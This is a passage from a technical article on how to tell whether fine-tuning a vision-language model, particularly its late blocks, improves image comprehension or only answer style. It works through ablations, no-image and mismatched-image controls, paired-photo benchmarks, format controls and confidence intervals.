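The paper describes this as a roughly threefold increase. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model depend more on these features, which is hard to explain as a change in style. The size of the increase is less certain, because the researchers found the features in the tuned model and list those with the largest effects there, which favours a bigger effect after tuning. If the earlier version was already poor at spatial questions, it also had less accuracy to lose.

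The study also shows that a drop on the target task is not enough to establish that the removed features are specific to that task. When the researchers chose features only because they were more active on spatial questions, removing them lowered scores by 15.1 points on spatial relations but by 25.9 on general image questions, so the removal had damaged the whole model. Removing the features chosen by the full selection method lowered the same scores by 12.3 and 0.1 points.

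Researchers could use the same test on a late-tuned model by removing features only in the tuned blocks. It would be evidence of better comprehension if removing a feature erased the gain on spatial questions, barely harmed the untuned model's performance and did not affect answers to unrelated questions. The frozen blocks can serve as a control because they are the same in both models, so any difference between dictionaries trained separately on them must come from the method itself.

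### Why the amount of change is a poor guide

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) shows that the layers whose states changed most are not necessarily where the model learned. The study measured hidden states before and after training at seven depths in 15 text models, and fitted a line to the amount of change. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard training runs, meaning that the change grew towards the output.

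Such a regular pattern may have little to do with what a model learns. Later layers are closer to the point where training measures the error, and they often receive larger updates. Billa therefore repeated some runs with an equal-step control. After each training step, he rescaled the update $\Delta W$ in every layer so that its size relative to the weights $W$ was the same:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} = 0.001$$

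The table shows the slopes for four models trained to predict the next word. In sequential blocks, such as LLaVA's, the feed-forward part receives the output of attention, while in parallel blocks both parts receive the same input.

| Model | Blocks | Standard training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
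| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In Pythia-160M, the pattern disappeared once the updates were equal. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, it was present even with equal updates, with a slope of 0.265, so the type of block alone does not determine whether the pattern appears. The training task also affected the slope, which went from 0.332 to −0.233 when Billa trained OPT-125M to tell sentences apart.

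Even if the slope remains after the control, it doesn't show that the late layers learned the most. Each hidden state is a running sum, so changes made in early blocks carry through to all later states. Billa's experiments also didn't include images or instruction tuning, and he tested equal steps only in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

Late-only tuning can change only the late layers, so finding the change there doesn't show whether the model understands images better. The size of the change doesn't show this either. Switching an answer from "three" to "3" might move the final state much further than correcting "2" to "3".

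### Separating a general shift from a response to the picture

A more useful check is to measure how much of the change is the same for every picture. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering alignment* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) captured the effects of fine-tuning in "shift vectors". Adding these to the original model's hidden states recovered concepts that the tuned model had learned. The researchers could also change the type of answer or the caption style this way, without training.

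For late-only tuning, a shift in the final hidden state has a simple effect. If $s$ is the average difference between the tuned and untuned models' final states, and we ignore the normalization step before the output layer, adding it to the untuned model gives

$$E(h + s) = Eh + Es$$

The term $Es$ raises or lowers each word's score by the same amount for every photograph. It cannot make the model more sensitive to the picture, but it can still correct some answers. Suppose the untuned model gives these scores:

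| Photograph | "two" | "three" | "three" after a shift of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Three apples | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Without the shift, the model answers "two" both times. The shift makes both answers right, so by the definition used here the model's comprehension has improved. But the third apple raises the score of "three" by 0.5 with or without the shift. The model was already responding to the apple, and the shift only corrected a general preference for "two".

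Researchers can therefore add the average shift to the untuned model and test it on new photographs. If the shifted model performs as well as the tuned one, the late blocks need not have learned any new way of using the image. If the tuned model is still better, and its advantage disappears when the image is withheld, the late blocks have learned to respond to the image in a way that the average shift cannot reproduce.

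## Checking from the answers whether comprehension improved

Most people who have to judge a tuned model cannot inspect its hidden states, but they can test it by asking questions. This also works on commercial models and measures what users get. However, a model can answer correctly without using the image. It may report three apples because the photograph shows three or because three is a common number of apples on a table. The easiest way to distinguish these cases is to repeat the test without the photographs.

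### Withholding the image

A model's image reliance is the share of its score that it loses when the images are removed. A model that scores 80% with the images and 50% without them has an image reliance of (80 − 50)/80 = 0.375.

Palacios and colleagues calculated this for 18 benchmarks, averaged it over four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, and compared it with the results of their own training runs. The advantage of tuning the middle blocks over tuning all the others tended to be larger on benchmarks that relied more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for both LLaVA and OneVision. On ScienceQA and MMMU, where models can do well using the text alone, the advantage shrank or reversed slightly.

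This suggests that training the outer blocks falls short on understanding the image as well as on the form of the answer. The evidence is only moderate, because a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained and some of the 18 benchmarks are closely related, such as the English and Chinese versions of MMBench. Image reliance was also measured on other models, so it describes the benchmarks rather than how the tuned models used the images.

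A score without images is informative only when compared with chance. If the questions in the example above are yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, chance is 50%, so a score of 50% means that the text did not help. If they have four options, chance is 25%, so the same score means that many answers can be guessed from the text. Image reliance is 0.375 in both cases, so it does not show this difference.

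Image reliance can also fall when a model gets better at using pictures. Suppose tuning raises the score with images from 80% to 88% and the score without them from 50% to 65%. Image reliance drops from 0.375 to 0.26. But before tuning, the images closed 30 of the 50 points that the model could not get without them, or 60%. After tuning they close 23 of 35, or 66%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, build their measure on this second ratio and multiply it by the score with images, so that an inaccurate model cannot do well:

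$$\text{EWA} = a_{\text{image}} \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{a_{\text{image}} - a_{\text{blank}}}{1 - a_{\text{blank}}}\right)$$

Here $a$ is accuracy as a fraction, and EWA stands for evidence-weighted accuracy. In the example it rises from 0.48 to 0.58.

One study asked 17 models that read pathology slides about metastases in lymph nodes, giving them a blank image, the whole slide, or only the region that experts had marked as the lesion. The results of this simple test were alarming, because most of the models gave identical answers in all three conditions.

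Refusals can distort the comparison. An untuned model may decline to answer when there is no picture, which counts as a wrong answer. Narrow tuning can stop these refusals, as the tests of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on missing images showed. The score without images then rises and measured image reliance falls, although the model may use pictures exactly as before. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, instead of the text it writes, avoids most of this problem.

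### Descriptions of pictures that were never there

A fluent description does not show that a model has used an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures without attaching any pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included the kind of instructions that evaluators often add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. They invented number plates and diagnoses, among other details. When repeatedly asked to diagnose a missing scan, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result.

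Adding an "unknown" option does not solve this. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, gave seven open models that option on yes-or-no questions about objects. With no image, six of the models almost never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

Models can often guess the right answer without seeing the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images or videos from six benchmarks, four commercial models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Their image reliance, the share of accuracy lost without the image or video, was therefore only 0.2 to 0.3. Part of the remaining accuracy is due to chance, since most of these questions are multiple choice. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it wasn't told. Telling a model about the missing image can therefore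 make a benchmark look less guessable than it is.

In the result most relevant to fine-tuning, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion weights on ReXVQA, a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that tuned the late blocks of an image model on such data could therefore see a large gain in accuracy without any improvement in how the model reads X-rays.

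A control run that tunes the same blocks on the same questions, but with blank images, can estimate how much of a gain comes from guessing from the text. If the control gains as much as the real run, the same improvement was possible without the images. The control may exaggerate the role of guessing, because a model trained without images is more likely to learn shortcuts in the text. A gain beyond the control's is therefore fairly good evidence that training on images taught the model something about them.

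Ordinary training gives a model little reason to avoid these shortcuts. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can ignore the image and still reach almost the same training loss as one that uses it, and that more data of the same kind will not distinguish the two models. Across the paper's ten domains, the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so measuring image reliance on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for measuring it on the task at hand.

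To remove guessable questions, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The filter had removed the lucky guesses and kept the questions the models had guessed wrong, so the remaining score is a poor measure of absolute ability.

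In a comparison before and after tuning, the filter that removes questions the model can answer without the image has to be run on both versions of the model. Suppose it is run only on the untuned version, with yes-or-no questions, and that version always guesses "yes" without an image. The remaining questions all have the answer "no", so a tuned model that has only switched its preference to "no" would get all of them right.

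It is also impossible to know for certain whether a model used the image to produce a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing, and treats the result only as a proxy. The comparison can't distinguish a model that read the image correctly, but would have guessed the same answer without it, from a model that ignored the image.

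### Changing the picture and keeping the question

A stricter test always includes a picture but varies it. *NaturalBench* (2024) groups two similar photographs with two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the photographs. For example, both photographs could show a kitchen table with a bowl on it, but only one would have an apple behind the bowl.

The model earns a point only if it is right about both photographs. If it ignores them, it gives the same answer twice and exactly one is right, so it scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random gets a pair right 25% of the time, and all four combinations of photograph and question right 1/16 of the time, or about 6.3%. The smaller Vicuna version of InstructBLIP, an older model, scored only 4.0% on these groups of four, probably because it kept repeating an answer.

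People get 92.1% of the benchmark's groups right. The best model in the benchmark's own table, OpenAI's o3, gets 55.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 47.3% and LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 12.7%. The newest models in the table are from 2025, and newer commercial models may do much better. On a cleaned subset, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report 30.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 31.1% for InternVL3.5-8B, both more recent small open models.

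A model can distinguish the two photographs in a pair and still fail it. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the photograph with the hidden apple and 0.7 for the one without it. It answers "yes" both times, although the apple raises the probability. *NaturalBench* tests for this by moving the threshold for "yes" separately for each item until the model has to give different answers to the two photographs. For groups of four, the threshold forces two answers of each kind. The table gives the percentage of pairs and groups that the models get right with and without this adjustment.

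| | Pairs | Pairs, adjusted | Groups | Groups, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.6 | 86.2 | 14.4 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.4 | 92.1 | 28.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 75.6 |

Accuracy from guessing also rises, because forcing two different answers leaves only two ways to answer a pair and six to answer a group. Even so, LLaVA ranks the two photographs correctly in 86.2% of pairs but answers only 38.6% of pairs correctly, so much of its failure comes from a fixed preference for one answer.

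Late tuning can easily change such a preference. Lan and colleagues use a decision margin, $\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which is about 2.20 for the first table in the example and 0.85 for the second. If tuning lowers both margins by 1.5, the probabilities of "yes" become 0.67 and 0.34, and the model now passes the pair. The difference between the margins is still 1.35. As with the average shift in the final hidden state, the answers improve but the model is no more sensitive to the apple. A changed preference is the likely explanation if tuning raises the ordinary pair score but leaves the adjusted score unchanged.

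The same example shows a weakness in a measure called paired sensitivity, which adds up how far the answer probabilities differ between the two pictures. It rises from 0.40 to about 0.65 here, even though the only change was the same for both photographs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model may react to irrelevant differences such as staining, so they check the direction of the difference too. They take the pairs where the model gives two different answers, one of which is right for the first picture, and count how often it gave that answer to the first picture rather than the second. If the differences in its answers were unrelated to the finding, this would happen 50% of the time.

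Each pair consists of real slides from two patients with the same type of cancer. The slides were prepared at the same institution, and the patients' pathology reports record opposite findings. Using real slides avoids the artefacts of edited pictures. But a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows only one section of it, so a model that reads every slide correctly will still fail some pairs.

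Lan and colleagues took everyday photographs with questions whose right answer was "yes" and edited out the object in question. LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed the object's presence in 97% of the original pictures, in 87% after the object itself was blacked out, and in 71% after the whole rectangle around it was covered. Some of these answers are understandable, since a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove still suggests a glove. The errors are harder to excuse in pictures where Gemini 3 had replaced the object with something unrelated. LLaVA still said "yes" for 63% of these, and Qwen3-VL-4B, the best of the six models tested, did so for 27%.

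None of these checks detects a model that has memorised the test pictures. Such a model uses the picture to look up the answer, so its score falls sharply when the image is missing, and it can pass paired tests too. Overlap between training and test data is common. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found 406 images that appeared in both the training and the test part of the released *NaturalBench* split. They also cite an audit of pathology data in which one popular training set contained 92.3% of the cases in a benchmark used to test models trained on it. The safest protection is to test on new photographs. For a hospital, these should come from patients, and ideally from a site, not included in the training data.

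Training on paired questions can itself raise the score. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,900 pairs, with LoRA in the attention layers, raised the group score of eight open models by 5 to 10 points on pictures they had not trained on. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 8.4% to 18.4%. A model that ignored the pictures would still score zero, so the gain depends on them. But it could come from correcting a preference for "yes" as well as from better perception, so the adjusted score is worth computing before and after training.

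### Keeping the picture and changing the form

The opposite approach is to leave the pictures alone and vary how the model has to answer. Let $k$ be the share of questions for which the model can work out the right answer, and $f$ the share of those answers that it gives in a form the scorer accepts. If guesses add nothing, the score is

$$s = k f$$

With $k = 0.7$ and $f = 0.6$, the score is 42%. Tuning that teaches only the form can raise $f$ to 1 and the score to 70%. Tuning on another task with a different form could lower $f$ to 0.4 and the score to 28%, which would make it seem that the model had forgotten a third of what it knew. In both cases $k$ is still 0.7. Format controls are meant to bring $f$ close to 1 for both models, so that any remaining difference comes from $k$.

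The most direct control is to give the untuned model the required answer format. A prompt can include a few worked examples, which was enough to make base text models respond almost like tuned ones in experiments by Lin and colleagues. Alternatively, constrained decoding lets the model choose only among permitted answers. Suppose the untuned model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as its first word, the letter C 0.2, and the other letters less. Without the constraint it writes a sentence, which a strict scorer rejects, but when restricted to letters it answers C. If answers like this are right often enough that the tuned model's advantage disappears, tuning had mostly taught it to answer with a letter.

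Both methods can distort the untuned model's score. A small model trained on one picture at a time may do poorly when the examples contain several, so text-only examples may be safer. Examples can also teach some of the task along with the format. Forcing the first token to be a letter prevents a model from working through the problem before answering, which can lower its score if it relies on that step. It makes sense to try more than one method, choose the best using questions outside the test set, and treat the tuned model the same way.

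Rewording the questions tests whether a gain depends on the phrasing used in training, just as paraphrases test an edited fact. "How many apples are there?" can become "Count the apples" or "Are there more than two apples?" The last version is a harder test because it also changes the form of the answer. A new version may be ambiguous or easier than the original, so people should answer the new versions too. A gain that remains after rewording doesn't prove better comprehension, because better guessing could also produce it.

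Shuffling the options deals with a preference for certain letters, such as the tendency to choose B that *NaturalBench* reports. One strict version asks a four-option question four times, with the right answer in each position once, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always chooses B scores 25% on single questions and zero under this rule, while random guessing succeeds once in 256 attempts. But shuffling doesn't change the text of the options, so a tuned model can still learn to pick the longest one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite 25,496 pathology questions in which the correct option was the longest of the four.

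If a model tuned on multiple-choice questions also names more findings correctly in its own words, without options to choose from, the gain is unlikely to come from handling option letters better. Free answers are harder to score, though. Exact matching rejects "three apples" when the reference is "3", while looser matching can reward hedging. Yoshida and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the correct label, so an answer that mentioned both "forward" and "backward" would always pass. A wrong answer also does not prove that the information is missing inside the model, as their study of arrows illustrates.

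Open-ended answers can make a model's comprehension look worse than it is. When Lan and colleagues asked a model which objects were in a picture, the object they were testing had a median rank of only 85 among the possible next tokens, although it was visible. They took this to mean that the model represents the object weakly, but it may also mean that few descriptions start with that object. The fall in rank to 458 after they replaced the object is more informative, because the wording of the request stayed the same.

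Many evaluations now use another language model to judge free-form answers. A judge that gives one overall rating can favour length and confidence, and fine-tuning readily changes both. If the question is how many apples are in a picture, a tuned model that describes the bowl, the table and the light may get a higher mark than one that just gives the right number. It is better to split each answer into separate statements, have the judge check them against the picture, and report both how much of the picture the answer covers and how much of the answer is false. Longer answers tend to raise both figures, so a gain in coverage alone is not convincing evidence of better comprehension. It also helps to compare the tuned model's answers with answers of the same length from the original model.

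### Forgetting that another task undoes

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, show how much a shift in output can look like a loss of understanding. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. They also tracked its average score, initially 76.4, on eight benchmarks it was not trained on. The table shows the results of tuning different parts of the model, averaged over three orders of the skills. The gain on each skill is measured just after training on it, and the last column gives the change in the eight-benchmark average after all five skills.

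| Part tuned | Gain on the skill | Change on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward matrices except the last in each block | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Some of the losses reversed when training moved on to another skill. When the full model was tuned, the benchmark average fell from about 76 to 63 after the counting stage, then rose to 74 after training on pathology questions. Those questions could hardly have retaught the model to read charts and documents, so it must have kept most of the ability it seemed to have lost. The score also recovered in another training order, in which birds followed counting.

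Zhu and colleagues suspected that counting had made the model too inclined to produce numbers. To measure this, they had it caption 100 pictures at various points during training. At every position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "3" or "three". If $\hat y$ is the caption for image $I$, $C$ the set of number tokens and $B$ the set of pictures, the numeric-token bias is

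$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{I \in B}\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat y|}\max_{v \in C}\ p(v \mid \hat y_{<j}, I)$$

For a five-token caption where this probability is 0.9 at one position and 0.02 at the other four, the bias is 0.196.

Tuning the whole language model or all the feed-forward matrices raised the bias sharply, while tuning only attention left it near its original level. Across methods and training steps, the bias had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the benchmark average. For example, when shown one picture, the original model described a white bed with a tan headboard and white pillows. After learning to count, it wrote "There is 1 pillows in this image." After the pathology stage, it described the bed and its headboard again.

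The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because both quantities change as training proceeds and checkpoints from one run are not independent. The recovery is more persuasive, because the bias fell during the pathology stage as the benchmark scores rose. Zhu and colleagues also predicted from their explanation that freezing the last feed-forward matrix in each block, which writes most directly to the output, would prevent much of the forgetting. The results in the fourth row of the table match this prediction. Still, the scores did not fully return to their original level. The researchers attribute this to a new bias from the pathology questions, but some real loss is also possible.

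The same reasoning applies to gains, such as the one in reading clocks. The untuned model told the time correctly in 1.1% of pictures, and tuning the language model on clocks alone added 72.6 points. The prompt specified the format and the scorer extracted the hour and minute, so a change of format probably doesn't explain the gain. A model that didn't use the picture would be right only when the clock happened to show the time it guessed. Better guessing could account for more of the 16.3-point gain in counting, because a few small numbers may be the right answers for many of the pictures.

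Zhu and colleagues also tried tuning only the last five of the language model's 28 blocks. The model learned little of the five skills and forgot little. Tuning the first 23 blocks instead improved the skills about as much as tuning all 28, and avoided much of the drop after counting. This supports the version of the claim in which late tuning is less efficient, although 23 blocks have far more capacity than five, and the learning rate was low. The results fit less well with the idea that late blocks quickly learn a new answer style, since some of the skills came with a fixed format that these blocks could have learned. VILA gained far more on IconQA from tuning just its last two blocks, so the benefit of late tuning appears to depend on the model, the task and the training settings.

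## A full test of one tuned model, with numbers

Results for VILA or LLaVA cannot settle the question for another model. A hospital with its own model and scans can learn most of what it needs from one experiment, in which it trains several versions of the model from the same starting point and asks them all the same questions.

### Six versions from one checkpoint

The starting point is one saved copy of the model, or checkpoint. If the new images call for a different connector, the hospital trains the connector first, with every block frozen, and then freezes it for the rest of the experiment. All versions then receive identical image vectors, and the untuned version already has whatever benefit connector training brings. For a model with 32 blocks, the versions could be these:

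| Version | Part that trains | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Nothing further | None |
| Output layer | Output layer | Real examples |
| Late | Blocks 24–31 | Real examples |
| Middle | Blocks 8–15 | Real examples |
| All | Blocks 0–31 | Real examples |
| Mismatched | Blocks 24–31 | The same questions and answers, with the images shuffled |

In the mismatched version, the question "How many apples are on the table?" keeps its answer, "three", but is paired with a photograph of a different table. The late blocks can still learn the answer format, the most common answers and any hints in the wording of the questions, but not how the answer depends on the picture.

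The shuffle should be random. Some images will still match their answers by chance, but the image won't help predict the answer. If every image were instead chosen to contradict its answer, the training answer to a yes-or-no question would always be the opposite of the truth, and a model could learn to read the image correctly and reply with the opposite.

The difference between the late and untuned versions is the whole gain from late tuning, including any gain from format. Comparing the late and mismatched versions isolates the benefit of training on the right images. The output-layer version shows how well the model can do by choosing different words for the same final states, so if the late version does better, the extra gain comes from computation inside the late blocks. Comparing the middle and late versions isolates the effect of depth, and the all-blocks version gives a rough upper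 limit.

A seventh version, with the middle blocks trained on shuffled images, is worth the extra training run. Without it, a higher score from tuning the middle blocks could mean that they are better at learning shortcuts.

### What has to match

Every version needs the same examples in the same batches, with the same number of updates. This is easy to get wrong when one version has no images. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a study of small models trained on limited data, packed text into fixed-length blocks for one of its no-image controls. With this packing, the standard model received 6,221 updates, compared with 6,827 for the original text-only model, so comparisons with the multimodal models mixed the effects of batching and vision. A second control kept the batches the same and removed only the images.

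The answers in the data also have to depend on details of the image. Zhou and colleagues point out the risk that a rough impression of the scene is enough to predict the answer. In that case, all six versions might learn the same shortcut, and we would learn more about the dataset than about the late blocks.

Each block in LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 202 million weights, so tuning eight late blocks trains as many weights as tuning eight middle blocks. The output layer has 131 million weights, and the all-blocks version trains four times as many as an eight-block version, so comparisons with either one mix the effects of position and capacity. With LoRA, the hospital can match the all-blocks version to the eight-block versions by giving all 32 blocks a quarter of the rank it gives eight. The output layer should stay frozen in the late and middle versions.

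Each version needs its own search for a learning rate, because a rate chosen for tuning 32 blocks may be too low for eight late ones. Palacios and colleagues used the developers' published rate, 0.00002 for LLaVA, wherever they placed the tuned blocks. A fair search tries the same list of rates for each version, since a version with more attempts would have more chances to find a good setting. It then picks the best rate on a validation set that is separate from the test questions. If five rates are equally good and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of the five will look about 0.9 points better than it really is.

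Finally, each version needs to be trained with several seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the order of the examples. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on questions it had answered incorrectly. This lowered its accuracy on a two-image test from 74.3% to 49.6%, averaged over five seeds. When they added examples with several images to the training data, accuracy with the first seed was 76.0%, which seemed to be a full recovery, but it was only 55.9% to 60.8% with the other four.

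### Earlier studies with wrong or missing information

The idea behind the mismatched version comes from research on text models. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a model with 770 million weights to carry out tasks from written instructions. In one experiment, they cut the task descriptions down to a list of permitted answers, or removed them if the task had no such list. The model did almost as well on new tasks as it did with full descriptions. In another, they replaced the worked example in each prompt with a wrong one. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task.

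Much of the gain came from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised the share of answers in a permitted form from 27% to 97%. It also raised accuracy on classification tasks from 12.78% to 43%, about the same as choosing a permitted answer at random (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so by then the model had learned more than the format.

This is a loose precedent, because the wrong examples appeared only in the prompt and the model still learned to produce correct answers.

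In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning on about 2,100 geometry problems, using the correct diagrams, blank images or randomly chosen diagrams. The blank images and random diagrams removed the link between image and answer. The table shows average scores on four tests of visual mathematics.

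| Training images | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Right diagrams | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random diagrams | 42.45 | 54.23 |

Random diagrams produced 54% of the normal gain in the smaller model. In the larger model, they did slightly better than the correct diagrams, but the 0.71-point lead could easily be chance.

Part of this improvement goes beyond style, because the models wrote out their reasoning, and being better at geometry helps with any diagram. Other studies have found similar benefits from training without images. *Magistral* (2025), from the AI company Mistral, found that reinforcement learning on text alone raised a model's score on the vision-only version of MMMU-Pro by 12 points, to 52.1%. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that supervised training on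 text improved scores for basic perception. Answers that became correct after training more often included a passage where the model reconsidered what it had first written, so part of the improvement may come from the model correcting its own mistakes.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, went further and dropped visual instructions. They trained on text-only instructions and image captions, then combined the image and text representations when running the model. The model reached leading results on several visual benchmarks. A model can evidently learn to solve a task from text and apply it to pictures, so a gain that appears without matching images may still help the model use the images it gets.

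### What a mismatched control can miss

Reinforcement learning tolerates wrong images. The model tries several answers to each problem, and training reinforces only those that match the reference. Most attempts based on the wrong image fail, so the model does not learn to imitate them. Supervised tuning, which most users do, trains the model to copy every reference answer, including those that the image contradicts.

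Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, measured how much harm wrong training answers can do. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on 100,000 examples and had GPT-4o replace 60% of the answers with wrong ones. The average score fell from 61.7 to 39.1, but recovered to 57.1 when they switched off 1.4% of the weights. In a further test, they left one type of task uncorrupted, and the model did about as well on it as after clean training. The wrong answers seem to have taught the model to answer incorrectly without destroying its abilities. If such a model served as the control, its low score would hide what it had learned about format, and the comparison would overstate how much the real images contributed.

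Training on shuffled images is milder than training on deliberately wrong answers, but it can still teach a model to ignore pictures. If format alone adds 10 points and ignoring the picture subtracts 2, the mismatched version gains only 8. A late version that gained 10 from format alone would then appear to have learned something from the images. Paired photographs would reveal this damage, because the mismatched version would distinguish them less well than the untuned one.

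The opposite error is also possible, because even training on correct pairs can weaken a model's use of images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a medical model trained by reinforcement learning that was most accurate, at 54.8%, when it received no image. If the late version also learns to ignore images, it may match the mismatched version even though its blocks could have learned more from better data.

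Two other controls avoid wrong pairs. One trains the late blocks on the untuned model's own answers, rewritten in the required form. The model had already produced the content of these answers, so any gain from them is mostly in form. Qi and Wang trained a similar control on 12,000 general examples, about two thirds of which used the model's own responses. The model's MMBench score rose from 77.6 to 83.5 with the official scoring program. When another language model extracted the answers from the text, the score was 85.6 before training and 85.4 after. The apparent gain of almost six points therefore came entirely from how the official program extracted the answers. This training covered all 36 blocks, so tuning does not have to be limited to the late blocks to produce a gain in style alone.

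The other control trains the model on correct pairs from a different skill in the same format. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on multiple-choice questions and tested it on spatial relations in a separate benchmark. The untuned model scored 62.8%. Training only on questions about colours, counts and parts of objects raised this to 66.1%, while training only on spatial questions raised it to 87.1%. Most of the gain therefore required spatial examples, not just practice with the format.

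### An invented example

The following scores are invented. They show how five of the versions might do on 2,000 test questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Gain over untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 52% | – |
| Mismatched | 60% | 8 points |
| Late | 62% | 10 points |
| Middle | 68% | 16 points |
| All | 69% | 17 points |

Late tuning raises the score from 52 to 62, a gain of 10 points. Tuning without matching images raises it to 60, a gain of 8. The 2-point difference is the benefit of training on the right images, as far as this control can measure it.

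Two points are 40 questions out of 2,000. Suppose that on 12% of the questions, or 240, one of the two versions is right and the other wrong. The late version must then be the right one on 140 and the mismatched version on 100. If $p$ is the share of questions on which they differ in this way, $d$ the difference in accuracy and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 - 0.02^2}{2000}} \approx 0.0077$$

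or about 0.8 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5 points. The calculation uses the fact that both versions answered the same questions. Treating the two scores as independent would double the standard error to 1.5 points, and the interval would run from −1.0 to 5.0.

Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on medical images and tested it on 2,000 questions. The tuned model gained 209 correct answers and lost 187, a net gain of 1.10 points. With $p = 396/2000$, the same formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point and an interval of −0.85 to 3.05, which matches the interval Wang reports from repeated resampling.

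In the invented example, the interval excludes zero, so the right images probably did help this late version answer more questions of this kind. But the calculation treats the two trained models as fixed. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.8 points, each run adds its own error:

$$\sqrt{0.77^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.4$$

The interval for the difference between the two training methods is then −0.7 to 4.7 points. If the average lead over five seeds per version were the same, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 to 3.8 points.

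Even a reliable 2-point lead would not mean that better comprehension accounts for exactly 2 points of the gain. The late version may use the picture to answer some questions that the mismatched version guesses correctly, and these cancel out in the comparison. The lead could also come from the shuffled images making the mismatched version worse. The example is therefore evidence against the claim that late tuning changes only style, but it does not refute it.

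Requiring the untuned model to answer in the same form would help show where the 8 points come from. If it then scores about 60%, they come from style. If it stays at 52%, the mismatched version has learned to guess or reason better. Testing the output-layer version would also help, because a score near 60% would show that most of the gain did not require the late blocks to compute anything new.

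The middle version leads the late one by 6 points. With 12% of questions again differing, the interval is 4.5 to 7.5, which supports the claim that late tuning is less efficient. The seventh version tests whether it is less efficient at teaching comprehension. If the middle blocks also score 60% with shuffled images, 8 points of their gain depend on the right images, compared with 2 for the late blocks. If they score 66%, only 2 points do, the same as for the late blocks. The 1-point lead of all blocks over the middle ones has an interval of −0.5 to 2.5 and could be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference would require about 9,400 questions.

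### From results to a verdict

The table combines these comparisons with paired photographs and with probes on the frozen states at the cut, where the late blocks begin.

| Scores | Further checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Late and mismatched agree within a narrow margin set in advance, and the untuned model catches up when it answers in the required form | No gain on paired photographs | Style only |
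| Late beats mismatched across seeds, and also beats the untuned model in the required form | Gain on paired photographs; a probe can read the detail at the cut | Better use of information already present |
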